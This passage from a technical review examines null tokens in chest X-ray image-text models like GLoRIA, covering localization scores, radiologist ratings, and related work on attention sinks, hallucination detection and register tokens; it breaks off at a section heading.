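The released GLoRIA model, with an AUROC of 69.07%, localizes far better than the "No Attn" model. Retraining GLoRIA on the collection that supplied the test images lowered its AUROC by 13 points, though it should, if anything, have helped.

MIMIC-CXR has more normal X-rays than CheXpert, which may be one reason but is probably not the main one. In CheXpert, 8.86% of images have the label "No Findings", while 21.80% of the training images in Chest ImaGenome have a report with no abnormal sentences. The variant trained only on abnormal sentences still reached just 55.89%. The training text may also matter, though no experiment isolates its effect. Huang and colleagues trained on the impression section, which summarizes a report's main findings, whereas McInerney and colleagues paired images with individual sentences.

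The null token has therefore only been tried on a model that localizes poorly. It might help a stronger model less, because that model would misplace fewer highlights. McInerney and colleagues could not add the null token to GLoRIA's original training because they did not have the CheXpert reports.

A few labelled examples also improved localization more than the token did. The 30-shot model reached an AUROC of 63.90% and an average precision of 52.80%, although it needed boxes for 60 examples, counting those used to decide when to stop training. Word masking, which needs no boxes, reached 61.44%.

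The "No Attn" maps are also nearly flat. Their average entropy is 5.849, about the same as attention spread evenly over 347 of the 361 regions. The baseline average is 5.857, and the maximum possible is 5.889. The 30-shot model has the most concentrated maps of the GLoRIA variants, but their entropy is still 5.677, equivalent to an even spread over about 292 regions.

McInerney and colleagues do not say whether the entropy includes the null token's share. If it does, that share can be at most about 3% on average, because putting more weight on a single slot would lower the entropy further. If they calculated the entropy from the image weights alone, rescaled to sum to 1, it cannot be used to infer the size of the null score.

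### What the radiologist preferred

The best evidence for the null token comes from the radiologist, who rated the "No Attn" model highest of all the GLoRIA variants for precision and intuitiveness. McInerney and colleagues chart these ratings and call the improvement over the retrained baseline stark. That baseline scored about the same as the released GLoRIA on both measures and clearly worse on recall.

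McInerney and colleagues recruited an experienced, board-certified radiologist, who chose a sentence for each image before seeing any heatmap and then rated every model's map for that sentence. The radiologist did not know which model had produced which map, and the program gave the models new aliases each time. In a further round, the radiologist wrote new sentences for six images and rated the released GLoRIA and the "No Attn" model on them, and the results were similar.

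McInerney and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one radiologist rate only 50 instances. That radiologist's preferences could account for part of the difference between models, and measuring agreement would require a second rater.

The radiologist noticed that a large share of report sentences do not refer to any particular spot. McInerney and colleagues suggest that the "No Attn" model may have succeeded because it can decline to highlight anything for these sentences. But their instructions for the ratings asked the radiologist to choose, where possible, a sentence about an abnormality in a specific place, and for most of those sentences the model should produce a good map. The token seems more likely to have helped during training, by letting the model learn less from words and sentences that match no region.

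The rating scale did not give credit for a correct blank map either, because the instructions put any map that does not strongly highlight part of the image in the lowest category for recall. The way the null score was displayed also caused some low ratings, which a later section covers. The radiologist's preference is therefore evidence that the null token improves the non-blank maps, but it does not show whether the model leaves the right maps blank.

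The ratings and the automatic scores often disagree. Word masking had the best AUROC of the models retrained without boxes, but its maps were relatively unintuitive. Across the 50 rated instances, the "No Attn" model's average precision was almost uncorrelated with intuitiveness. One reason is that a map can match the boxes without marking the finding. For the sentence "Blunting of the left costophrenic angle suggests small effusion", the finding is in the small corner between the ribs and the diaphragm. The 30-shot model's map covered almost the whole box around the left lung but very little of the small box around that corner. McInerney and colleagues chose this example to illustrate this kind of failure, so it does not show how common such failures are.

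### Sensitivity to changes in the text

The left-right swap lowered AUROC most for the 30-shot model, then for the "No Attn" model, and then for the model trained on abnormal sentences. Shuffled boxes and random sentences also affected these three models most, but they affected the abnormal-sentence model more than the "No Attn" model. This is what one would hope for from the token, since a model that can ignore uninformative words should depend more on words like "left". McInerney and colleagues still consider all three models less intuitive than they should be.

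A second measure shows no such benefit. It compares each model's map for the true sentence with its map for a random one, using a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of weights are identical and grows as they differ. The average is 0.04 for both the baseline and the "No Attn" model. On abnormal sentences the token makes a difference of 0.01 (0.05 against 0.04), the smallest that two decimal places can show.

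The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on how the pixels rank by weight, whereas the divergence depends on the size of the weights. Suppose a map gives every region in the left half of the image 10% more weight than every region in the right half, and a change of text reverses this. The AUROC for a box around the left half would drop from 100% to 0%, but the divergence would be below 0.01. The token may therefore have changed which regions get slightly more weight while leaving the weights almost as flat as before. Such a change is useful if a program stretches the colours from the lowest weight to the highest, but it is weak evidence that the model strongly associates the sentence with one place.

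By contrast, changing the text hardly affected the released GLoRIA's AUROC, even though its divergence of 0.08 is twice that of the "No Attn" model. Its maps change with the text, but this doesn't bring them closer to the right boxes.

McInerney and colleagues also tried replacing the named condition in sentences built from templates, such as "There is atelectasis in the left costophrenic angle." They drew no conclusion because the control model's score also changed considerably, even though the text should not have affected it.

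### The cost in matching sentences to images

Adding the null token slightly reduced the model's ability to match text with images, which is the task it trains on. The test compares an image with a sentence from the image's report and a random sentence from another report. The model succeeds if the sentence from the image's report gets the higher similarity, so chance accuracy is 50%. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.3% using the local similarity, which depends on attention, and from 82.9% to 81.9% using the global similarity, which compares the whole image with the whole sentence.

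The null token plays no direct part in the global similarity, so the one-point drop there must come from changes in the encoders that both similarities share, or from ordinary variation between training runs. Local accuracy did not fall consistently either. On sentences about one lung, the token raised it from 62.8% to 70.9%.

A small loss like this would be acceptable if the maps became more useful, because matching and localizing are different tasks. The released GLoRIA localizes best of the models that learned without boxes, but its local accuracy is only 55.2%. A developer who picked the one that best matches sentences would get worse maps.

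### Why failing models highlight edges and corners

Many of the models tended to highlight the edges or corners of the X-ray when they were wrong. McInerney and colleagues suspect this is because these areas look alike in most images.

The contrastive loss could encourage this just as it encourages the use of a null token. Moving the attention weight of a word like "is" from the lungs to a black corner removes most of the noise the word adds to the matching score. The corner then works as an unintended null token, except that the heatmap shows it as a finding.

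GLoRIA's image processing may create such static regions. Huang and colleagues shrink the longer side of each X-ray to 256 pixels and pad the shorter side with zeros to make a square, so any X-ray that wasn't already square has blank strips along its edges.

The control model's AUROC of 38.88% fits this account. It is lower than the 50% or so that might be expected from a model with no link between text and image, because the control consistently gave more weight to pixels outside the boxes than inside them. The boxes mostly surround the lungs and other anatomy, so the extra weight probably went to the margins. The control's weights are almost perfectly even, so the difference is very slight and only a ranking of pixels would reveal it.

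McInerney and colleagues call the behaviour misleading and not quantifiable, but a rough measurement seems possible. The outermost ring of the 19 by 19 grid has 72 of the 361 regions, or about 20%, so maps that regularly have much more than 20% of their image weight there are skewed towards the edges. Comparing this share for the baseline and the "No Attn" model would show whether the null token takes over the weight that used to go to the corners. Their paper doesn't make this comparison, so that explanation remains a hypothesis.

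### Work since 2022

No known later study has repeated this experiment, used the token in another chest X-ray model, or tested it with more radiologists. The evidence for the token's effect on these maps comes from a single trained model.

Researchers have continued to use GLoRIA and the same data. BenchX, a framework for comparing medical image-text models, provides a version of GLoRIA retrained on MIMIC-CXR. BenchX's *GLoRIA Checkpoint Model Card* lists classification, segmentation and report generation as the model's main uses, but not scoring attention maps against text.

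*Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) introduces CheXLoc, a model that gives clinically important words more influence when it aligns words with image patches. The experiments suggest that this alignment improves report generation. This weighting could reduce the noise from uninformative words like "is", much as the null token may. It does not solve the problem of an important word whose finding is absent, such as "effusion" in "No effusion is present".

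## What the null score says about correctness and abnormality

A useful null score would be high when the map is wrong or when there is nothing to highlight. McInerney and colleagues tested for both patterns using the annotated X-rays of Chest ImaGenome. The null score of their "No Attn" model had a correlation of −0.30 with the map's IOU at the 10% cut-off and −0.47 with whether the image contained an abnormality. Higher null scores therefore tended to occur with poorer maps and with normal X-rays.

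They conclude that the score could help identify cases where the model should withhold its map. IOU at the 10% cut-off is a sensible measure for this because it correlated more strongly than any other automatic measure with the radiologist's ratings of intuitiveness. The null score's correlations with the ratings themselves are harder to interpret because the way the program displayed the score lowered some of the ratings.

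### How strong the two links are

A straight-line relationship with the null score accounts for 9% of the variation in IOU (the square of the −0.30 correlation). If both quantities followed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the map with the lower null score would have the higher IOU in about 60% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

For abnormality, which is a yes-or-no property, AUROC is easier to interpret than a correlation. McInerney and colleagues do not report one, but the correlation allows a rough estimate. Suppose that half of the cases are abnormal and that the null scores of the normal and abnormal cases follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance d between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is then

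$$d=\frac{2\times 0.47}{\sqrt{1-0.47^2}}\approx 1.06$$

and the AUROC is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)=\Phi(0.75)\approx 77\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A randomly chosen normal case would have a higher null score than a randomly chosen abnormal one about 77% of the time. If only one case in five were abnormal, the same correlation would correspond to about 83%.

Real null scores don't follow bell curves, however. They lie between 0 and 1, and McInerney and colleagues found that they were often too low to notice on the display or high enough to saturate the heatmap. As an extreme case, suppose every score is close to either 0 or 1. With equal numbers of normal and abnormal cases, all three patterns in this table give a correlation of −0.47.

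| Normal cases with a score near 1 | Abnormal cases with a score near 1 | AUROC | Abnormal share of all cases with a score near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0% | 68% | 0% |
| 73.5% | 26.5% | 73.5% | 26.5% |
| 100% | 64% | 68% | 39% |

In the top row, a score near 1 guarantees that the case is normal, although most normal cases don't get one. In the bottom row, a score near 1 gives the user little information about whether the case is normal, and a program that withheld every map with such a score would hide the maps for 64% of the abnormal cases. A developer can't determine which pattern the model follows from the correlation alone, so McInerney and colleagues would have to publish the distribution of scores in each group.

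Sampling error is a smaller concern. If each of the 1,000 hand-checked image-report pairs supplied one independent case, the 95% confidence intervals would be about −0.24 to −0.36 for IOU and −0.42 to −0.52 for abnormality. These intervals do not include variation between training runs, which could be larger.

### Wrong maps or normal X-rays

The null score's correlation with IOU may partly reflect its correlation with normality. Sentences about normal findings often have boxes over both lungs, and larger boxes lower the highest possible IOU. At the 10% cut-off, the maximum is 50% for boxes that cover a fifth of the image and 20% for boxes that cover half. Because normal cases also tend to have higher null scores, the null score could correlate negatively with IOU even if it contained no information about whether the highlight was in the right place.

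This argument applies best to accurate maps. If the highlight is placed at random, larger boxes raise the expected IOU slightly, from about 7% when they cover a fifth of the image to about 9% when they cover half. The "No Attn" maps are only a little better than chance, so box size could raise or lower the correlation. The model's average IOU at the 10% cut-off was 4.17% over all cases and 6.54% over the abnormal ones, so normal cases had a lower average IOU, which would contribute to the −0.30.

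A partial correlation estimates how much of the link would remain after removing the linear effect of abnormality. It depends on the correlation between IOU and abnormality, here called ρ:

$$r_{\text{partial}}=\frac{-0.30+0.47\rho}{\sqrt{(1-0.47^2)(1-\rho^2)}}$$

The link between null score and IOU would shrink to −0.24 if ρ were 0.2, shrink to −0.14 if ρ were 0.4, and vanish if ρ were 0.64. The subset averages allow a rough estimate of ρ. If half of the cases are abnormal, the normal ones have an average IOU of about 1.80%. ρ would then be 0.64 if the standard deviation of IOU were 3.7 percentage points, and about 0.4 if it were 6. Both standard deviations are plausible given the overall average IOU of 4.17%, so normality could account for some or all of the apparent link with correctness.

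Box size alone does not seem to explain the gap between normal and abnormal cases. The retrained baseline, which has no null token, was evaluated against the same boxes, but its average IOU was nearly the same over all cases (3.80%) as over the abnormal ones (3.86%). Training with the null token may have improved the maps for abnormal sentences and worsened those for normal ones, which would be a reasonable tradeoff.

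The calculation itself may also create part of the link. As the previous section explained, the published IOU values do not fit the published precision. If the program selects highlighted pixels by the size of their weights instead of their rank, a high null score leaves fewer pixels above the cut-off and lowers the IOU even if the highlight stays in the same place. Anyone with access to the images could test this by running the released code with a cut-off based strictly on rank.

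The choice of measure also affects which maps look worse. Of the brightest 10% of pixels, 38.97% fell inside the boxes across all cases and 35.93% across the abnormal ones. By this measure the model did slightly better on normal cases, probably because large boxes are easy to hit. The correlation between the null score and precision could therefore be weaker than −0.30, or even positive.

The simplest way to separate correctness from normality would be to calculate the correlation within abnormal cases only, ideally controlling for box area. The appendix to McInerney and colleagues' paper charts correlations for each model, but over the full hand-checked set, which mixes normal and abnormal cases. Those charts could at most supply ρ for the adjustment above, and that adjustment assumes linear relationships, which scores near 0 and 1 are unlikely to follow.

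### What the sentence already gives away

The link with abnormality has a different weakness. The sentence itself usually states whether the finding is normal, and the null token's logit depends only on the text. If training made the null vector strongly match words such as "no" and "clear", the null score would correlate with normality even if the image contributed nothing. A program that searched for the word "no" might do about as well, and a doctor who has read "No effusion is present" learns nothing new from a score that only repeats it.

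The labelling also matters. The team describes the −0.47 as a correlation with whether an image contains an abnormality, but they define their abnormal subset by whether the sentence mentions at least one condition as present. The report on an X-ray with an effusion may well also include "No pneumothorax". That sentence is normal even though the image is abnormal, and a blank map would be appropriate for it.

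A better test would keep a sentence such as "There is a pleural effusion" fixed and compare its null scores on X-rays with and without an effusion, so that any difference came from the images. McInerney and colleagues changed sentences and boxes to see how the maps responded, but they did not report the effect on the null score.

Such a test should also include the text-image similarity score that the model already computes. In the "No Attn" model, the local similarity correlated somewhat with each of the radiologist's ratings, and CARZero's matching probability fell sharply when the text named the wrong side. If the similarity score already identifies the poor maps, a developer would need evidence that the null score improves on it.

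Normal sentences may get high null scores because they are so common that each fits many X-rays in a batch. The null score would then measure how little the image helps with the training task, and the absence of a finding would be only one of several reasons for a high score. There are clearer examples of this in research on image captions.

### Words that a caption model can guess

*Knowing When to Look* (Lu, Xiong et al., 2016) introduced the visual sentinel for a model that captions photographs. The model generates one word at a time with an LSTM, a network that keeps a running memory of what it has processed. Earlier captioning models attended to the image for every word, even "of". Lu and colleagues wanted their model to be able to rely on its memory for such words.

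The image encoder divides the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of 49 regions. For each new word, a small network compares the LSTM's current state h_t with every region and produces 49 logits. The model also computes the sentinel vector s_t from the LSTM's memory m_t:

$$s_t=g_t\odot\tanh(m_t)$$

Here g_t is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes afresh for each word, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The result is a selection from what the memory contains at that moment. The sentinel receives its own logit from a similar comparison with h_t, and the softmax runs over all 50 logits. The sentinel's share, β_t, is the null score for that word. The model then combines the sentinel with the attention-weighted summary of the image, c_t:

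$$\hat c_t=\beta_t s_t+(1-\beta_t)c_t$$

The model predicts the word from this mixture and the LSTM's state. As in the "No Attn" model, nobody labels which words need the image. Training rewards the model only for giving high probability to the words in human captions, so β_t rises when the memory is more useful than the image regions for predicting the word.

Lu and colleagues call 1 − β the visual grounding probability. In their example captions, it was above 0.9 for words such as "red", "rose", "doughnuts", "woman" and "snowboard", and low for "of". When they averaged it for each word over all generated captions, it was high for objects, attributes and numbers ("cat", "yellow", "three") and low for "the", "of" and "to". More abstract words such as "during" fell in between. The model learned this ordering from the captions and images, without any information about grammar.

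The same word can have different scores in different places. "A" usually has a high grounding probability at the start of a caption, where the model needs the image to tell whether there is one object or several. The probability is much lower in "on a table", because things are rarely on more than one table.

The word "phone" gets a relatively low grounding probability because it often follows "cell", so the model can predict it without the image. A phone is still visible in the photograph, and a user might well want to see it highlighted. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish such words from non-visual ones. A high null score in this model therefore means that the image was redundant for predicting the word, and the object may still be present.

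Radiology reports have many predictable phrases. In a report generator with a visual sentinel, "effusion" might get a high null score after "small right pleural", although it names the finding that a doctor would want to locate. The "No Attn" model receives the finished sentence and does not have to predict its words, so it would not have this problem. Its contrastive loss could still have a similar effect on very common findings.

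The scores also depend on the training data, so a score from one dataset is a poor guide to whether a word generally describes something visible. Lu and colleagues trained their model on two collections of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr30k, and ranked the words common to both by grounding probability. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.483. "Sheep" and "railing" scored high only on COCO, and "hair" and "run" only on Flickr30k. Lu and colleagues attribute this to differences in what the photographs show and possibly in the amount of training data. Scores also varied among related words, with the model attending to the image most for "crossing", less for "cross" and least for "crossed".

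Adding the sentinel to the model improved its captions. Their CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, rose from 0.493 to 0.531 on Flickr30k and from 1.029 to 1.085 on COCO.

The effect on localization was much smaller. For each object word in a generated caption, Lu and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright area of the attention map and compared it with the annotated box. The average IOU was 0.362 without the sentinel and 0.373 with it. Uniform dimming by the sentinel can't explain the gain, because they rescaled each map to a maximum of 1. Most likely, words like "of" interfered less with the training of the image attention. The two models also wrote different captions, which gave 5,981 objects in one case and 5,924 in the other, and this could explain part of the gain.

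The attention for the word "of" spread around the borders and corners of photographs when the model had no sentinel, similar to the edge and corner highlights in the chest X-ray maps. With the sentinel, the word had a low grounding probability, which limited how much this attention could disturb training. These are only a few examples, but they support the idea that borders can serve as an unintended null token in very different models.

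Lu and colleagues did not report whether words with a high β were more often wrong. Their results are good evidence about when a model relies on the image, but they don't show that a null score can detect errors.

### Attention as a sign of false answers

Researchers have tested the connection with errors more directly in language models. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) tried to use attention sinks to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no support in the input.

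Their method, SinkProbe, begins with a sink score for every token in a text of T tokens. For token i, in one attention head, the score is

$$s_i=\frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T}A_{u,i}$$

where A_{u,i} is the attention weight from token u to token i. This is roughly the average attention that the token receives from the text after it. SinkProbe keeps the highest few scores from each head, without recording which tokens they belong to, and combines them into one long list. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights the numbers and adds them up, then estimates whether the answer is false.

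Binkowski and colleagues tested this on four language models and seven sets of questions. Another language model labeled the answers by comparing them with reference answers, and people reviewed some of the labels. The classifier was evaluated with five-fold cross-validation. The table gives SinkProbe's AUROC in percent.

| Test | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi 3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
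| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.5 | 85.4 | 82.4 | 81.1 |
| UMWP (maths word problems) | 75.7 | 89.6 | 87.9 | 87.6 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 83.5 | 87.7 | about 88 | 87.8 |
| NQ-Open (general knowledge) | 75.8 | 82.1 | 78.9 | 78.7 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 76.9 | 76.4 | 79.8 | 79.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78.5 | 76.1 | 77.8 | 82.1 |
| HaluEvalQA (hallucination test) | 84.7 | 84.6 | 89.0 | 84.9 |

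SinkProbe had the best result of seven attention-based methods in 23 of the 28 combinations. Its lead was usually only about 1%, often less than the variation between the five rounds of testing. Sink scores predicted errors well above chance in every combination, which matters more for null tokens than SinkProbe's lead over the other methods.

However, SinkProbe has two large advantages over a single null score. It learns from answers already labelled true or false, and it uses 6,720 numbers for Llama 3.2 3B and 12,800 for Mistral Nemo. A version trained to use as few of these as possible still kept 1% to 4% of them, or 38 to 510 numbers. The classifier also learns separately for each number whether a high value counts for or against the answer, so the results do not support a general rule that more attention on a sink means a worse answer.

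Two of the competing methods suggest how much these advantages help. Both measure how strongly tokens attend to themselves. One combines the measurements into a single score without any training, and its AUROC averaged 70% across the 28 combinations. The other feeds the separate values from the layers and heads into a trained classifier. It averaged 79% and did better in every combination. An untrained null score is more like the first method, so SinkProbe's average of 82% probably overstates what such a score could achieve.

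Another trained method uses the spread of attention instead of sinks. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) measures how far each head's attention departs from an even spread over the T available tokens. This divergence equals ln T minus the entropy, so it is zero when attention is completely even. A logistic regression on the averages for all heads predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of 83.5% to 84.6% on TriviaQA and 76.7% to 94.5% on GSM8K, depending on the language model. The AUROC was about 90% on TruthfulQA, but from only 216 examples.

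van Dijk also checked whether simpler properties could explain the result. The length of the prompt, the length of the answer and the number of digits in it were all close to useless as predictors, or weakly pointed the wrong way. Removing the 50 most influential heads did no harm on TriviaQA, where the AUROC went from 85.8% to 87.2%, so many heads seem to carry overlapping information.

The same measure is easy to apply to the chest X-ray maps, where the average "No Attn" map has a divergence of only 0.04 because its weights are nearly even. GLoRIA also has only one attention step between text and image, so a classifier could not combine many heads as van Dijk's does. Van Dijk expects some false answers to come from strong attention to misleading tokens, so concentrated attention may not mean that an answer is correct.

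### What works without labels

The null score needs no labelled errors, so the fairest comparison is with other methods that don't need them. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) found that some heads in language models normally attend strongly to the previous token, but attend to it much less when the model produces a false token. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry holds in a portrait of Henry VIII. The correct answer was gloves and a dagger. When the model wrote "falcon" instead, one head's attention to the previous token dropped sharply.

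RAUQ, the method from Vazhentsev and colleagues, selects the head in each layer with the highest average attention to the previous token. It then calculates a confidence value for each token from that head's attention, the probability the model gave the token, and the confidence in the token before it. An uncertain token therefore lowers the confidence in later tokens, even when they follow naturally from it. Across twelve datasets and nine language models, the researchers report better results than existing methods with less than 1% extra computation.

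RAUQ shows that attention can help detect errors without labelled examples, but it combines attention with token probabilities, which the null score does not include. The choice of head also mattered, because the difference between correct and incorrect answers largely disappeared when Vazhentsev and colleagues averaged attention over all heads in a layer.

Averaging the null scores of all the words in a sentence could hide an informative score in the same way. Nobody has published a comparison of the sentence average with the score of the clinically important word alone, although the comparison would require no new training.

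### Errors that follow a sink

Errors may also cluster at particular points in a text. In *SAGE*, Shukla and Kira (2026) found that 88.4% of hallucination errors in models that describe images occurred within the five tokens after a sink token. They suggest that sinks mark the points where a model finishes describing one thing and starts on another, when it is more likely to stop drawing on the image.

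The 88.4% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of correct tokens also fall within five steps of a sink. Shukla and Kira detect sinks from a preset list of punctuation marks and connecting words such as "and" and "or", which are common in ordinary descriptions. If six other tokens separated each sink from the next, five of those six, or 83%, would fall in the window whether they were right or wrong. Finding 88.4% of the wrong tokens there would then be only slightly more than expected. If twelve tokens separated the sinks, only 42% would fall in the window, and 88.4% would be about twice the expected share.

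SAGE's sinks also work differently from a null token. A comma or an "and" triggers a check, however much attention it receives. The program picks out the nouns and adjectives since the last sink and makes two maps of the image. One shows the sink token's attention to the image. The other uses Grad-CAM to find the regions where small changes in the image features would most affect the model's output for those words. If the maps overlap enough, the program strengthens the attention to the image. Otherwise, it weakens that attention so that the model can draw on other regions.

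Shukla and Kira report average relative improvements of 10.65% on the COCO photographs and 7.19% on AMBER, another hallucination benchmark. These results support the whole procedure, including the comparison with Grad-CAM, but do not establish that the weight on a sink predicts an error. Shukla and Kira note that even the overlap between the two maps only determines how to adjust the attention and does not classify a statement as true or false.

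The more useful idea for the null token is to compare the attention map with a Grad-CAM map. If the two disagree, that would be a reason to distrust the attention map even when the null score is low, and the null score alone would not reveal the problem.

### Recognizing unfamiliar images

An X-ray may also be abnormal in a broader sense, by differing from everything the model saw in training. Register tokens can help detect such images. In *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation*, Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on ImageNet photographs using versions of DINOv2 with registers. The classifier's input combined the model's usual summary token with the average of the register vectors. They tested whether it could recognize images from six other collections, including textures and house numbers, as unfamiliar.

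The error rate is the share of unfamiliar images that the classifier wrongly accepted when the cut-off was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. For the largest model, with the classifier's highest class probability as the measure of familiarity, the average error rate was 37.86% using the average of the image patches and 33.95% using the registers instead. AUROC rose only from 90.45% to 91.14%.

This method uses the contents of the registers, not how much attention they receive, and it requires a classifier trained on labelled photographs. The improvement is therefore not evidence that a high weight on a null token indicates an unfamiliar image.

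Yellapragada and colleagues also measured familiarity with an energy score, which is closer to the null score. In its standard form, it is the negative log-sum-exp of the classifier's logits, and the same pooling gives L in the null score formula. If the null logit is constant, ranking images by null score is the same as ranking them by −L. Unlike the highest class probability, both scores change when all the logits they pool rise or fall by the same amount.

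With registers, the energy score reduced the average error rate from 33.95% to 20.86% in the largest model, from 32.17% to 21.59% in the middle one and from 33.48% to 22.96% in the smallest. So the common level can be a good indicator of unfamiliar images, at least for the class logits of a trained classifier. But among models trained without registers, the energy score helped only the largest. It raised the error rate from 40.1% to 43.77% in the middle model and from 40.01% to 58.51% in the smallest. A developer would therefore have to test a null score on each new model before relying on it to flag unfamiliar X-rays.

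## Whether attention on the null token means the image was not used

If the null score is 90%, the image regions share the other 10% of the attention. The null score describes one attention step, and the X-ray can still affect the output through that 10%, through the null score itself, or through parts of the model that the null token does not touch. A high null score therefore doesn't show that the model hardly used the X-ray, though a user could easily read it that way.

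### A 90% weight can contribute almost nothing

The output of an attention step is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With a null token in slot 0, this is

$$o=a_0v_0+a_1v_1+\dots+a_Mv_M$$

A slot's effect therefore depends on both its weight and its value vector. Suppose the only image region has the value (1, 0) and 10% of the weight, and the null token has the other 90%. The result depends on the null token's value.

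| Null token's value | Output | Contribution of the image | Contribution of the null token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.02) | (0.1, 0.018) | 97% | 3% |
| (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1% | 99% |
| (−0.05, 0) | (0.055, 0) | 182% | −82% |

When the null value is near zero, as in the top row, the output points within about 10 degrees of the image vector. GLoRIA's cosine similarity compares only directions, so its result would be almost the same without the null token. If the null value is as long as the image vector, the output points 84 degrees away from the image vector.

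The contributions in the table follow a formula that Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) propose in *Contribution Weights*:

$$c_j=a_j\cdot\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\cdot\cos(v_j,o)$$

The double bars mean the length of a vector, and the cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The contributions always sum to 100%, but a slot that works against the output has a negative contribution, as in the bottom row.

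To test the formula, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked the tokens in four language models by several measures of importance. They set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse each model predicted text, then did the same for the lowest-ranked tokens. Raw attention weights ranked the tokens least accurately. Multiplying them by the length of the value vector improved the ranking, and including the vector's direction improved it further. The main tests left attention sinks in place, so they support the formula mostly for ordinary tokens.

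Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude from the geometry of the value vectors that sinks actively suppress information. The first token's value vector tends to point against those of the other tokens, so attention on it cancels part of their combined contribution. Earlier work mostly describes sinks as passive stores for surplus attention.

The "No Attn" model is probably closest to the middle row of the table, because its null vector serves as both key and value. A null vector of length zero would have a logit of 0 for every word, and its score could reach 90% only if the 361 region logits were around −8.1. A longer null vector that matches the word well can reach a high score more easily, but it also contributes a lot to the output. McInerney and colleagues do not report the null vector's length, though anyone could read it from the released model.

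### The null score itself depends on the image

The image may be the reason that the null vector supplies nearly all of the output. Suppose the null logit for "effusion" is 8. On an X-ray where all 361 regions have a logit of 0, the null score is 89%. On another X-ray, where one region has a logit of 10 and the rest have 0, the null score is 12%. The summary for "effusion" is close to the null vector in the first case and close to that region's vector in the second, so the two X-rays can get very different matching scores.

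The model put 89% of the attention on the null token because it compared the word with every image region and none matched well. Similarly, a doctor who searches both lungs on an X-ray and finds no fluid has used the X-ray, even though there is nothing to point to. When a sentence describes an absent finding, a high null score may therefore be how the image affects the result.

### Routes that bypass the null token

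GLoRIA's global similarity, which compares the whole X-ray with the whole text, does not use the null token. In the "No Attn" model, global similarity picks the right sentence more often than local similarity does. If every word had a null score of 100%, the regional summaries would be identical for all X-rays, but the global vectors would still differ.

Information also moves between regions before the attention step. In GLoRIA's convolutional image encoder, each region's vector depends on a wider area of the image than the region itself. A small attention weight on a corner region can therefore bring in information from the neighbouring lung.

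Larger models have many attention heads and layers, each with its own weights. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They define a visual sink as an image token that gets at least 100 times an even share of the image attention and lies outside the object in question. Heads that sent most of their image attention to such sinks gave the object about a tenth of an even share, while other heads gave it 10 to 30 times an even share.

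Layers differed as much as heads. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended image token lay on the object in 80% of images at the best layer, but in none at the layer with the strongest sinks. Image information added to the token vectors in a middle layer stays there, because each later layer only adds to them. A null score taken from one late layer, or averaged over all heads, could therefore be high even if earlier layers had already extracted the necessary information from the image.

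### What visual sinks contain

Zhang and colleagues also removed the visual sinks to see whether the models needed them. The visual sinks' keys pointed in almost the same direction as the key of the text sink, the text token that receives the most attention from the question. The researchers edited the visual sinks' keys to remove this resemblance and left all queries and values unchanged.

Four models had strong visual sinks and could attend to the whole prompt in every layer. In these models, the freed attention went back to the text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. The object gained no attention, and accuracy changed by at most three points. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink's share rose from 57% to 67%, accuracy stayed at 73%, and 99% of the answers did not change.

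So little changed because the sinks' value vectors were less than a tenth as long as those of a typical image token. At the layer where the sinks were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the image attention but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's length.

The text sink is the closest equivalent to a null token in these models. It receives more than half of the question's attention in Qwen3-VL-8B, yet the model answers most questions about small details in photographs correctly, so it is almost certainly using the photographs. More attention on the image also doesn't mean that the model uses it better. When Zhang and colleagues redirected the sinks' attention to the rest of the image, attention on the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not improve.

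The Gemma-4 models are an exception. Most of their layers can attend only to nearby tokens, so question tokens cannot attend to the text sink there, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the output of those layers. Removing their contribution changed the output's direction much more than in the other models with strong sinks, a difference that an attention map alone would not show. The cosine between the old and new outputs was 0.02 to 0.67, compared with at least 0.98 in those other models.

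Sinks can also hold information about the main subject of the picture. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studied sinks that arise in the vision encoder, before the language model receives the image. In LLaVA-7B, three to five tokens per image had unusually long vectors, and the language model gave them about seven times as much attention as other image tokens. The researchers passed these tokens through the language model in isolation and recorded which words it produced. For 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the sink tokens mostly led to words for the main subject, but ordinary tokens did so much less often.

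Luo and colleagues then gave the language model either only the sink tokens or only the others. With the sink tokens alone, the model did well on questions about simple images as a whole, whereas removing them helped with questions about details in complex images. Zhang and colleagues found that visual sinks depended mainly on the language model, which does not contradict this result. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models, and only InternVL3.5-8B had strong sinks. The origin of a sink therefore matters when interpreting its weight, and the "No Attn" vector belongs to neither type.

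### The dispute over attention as explanation

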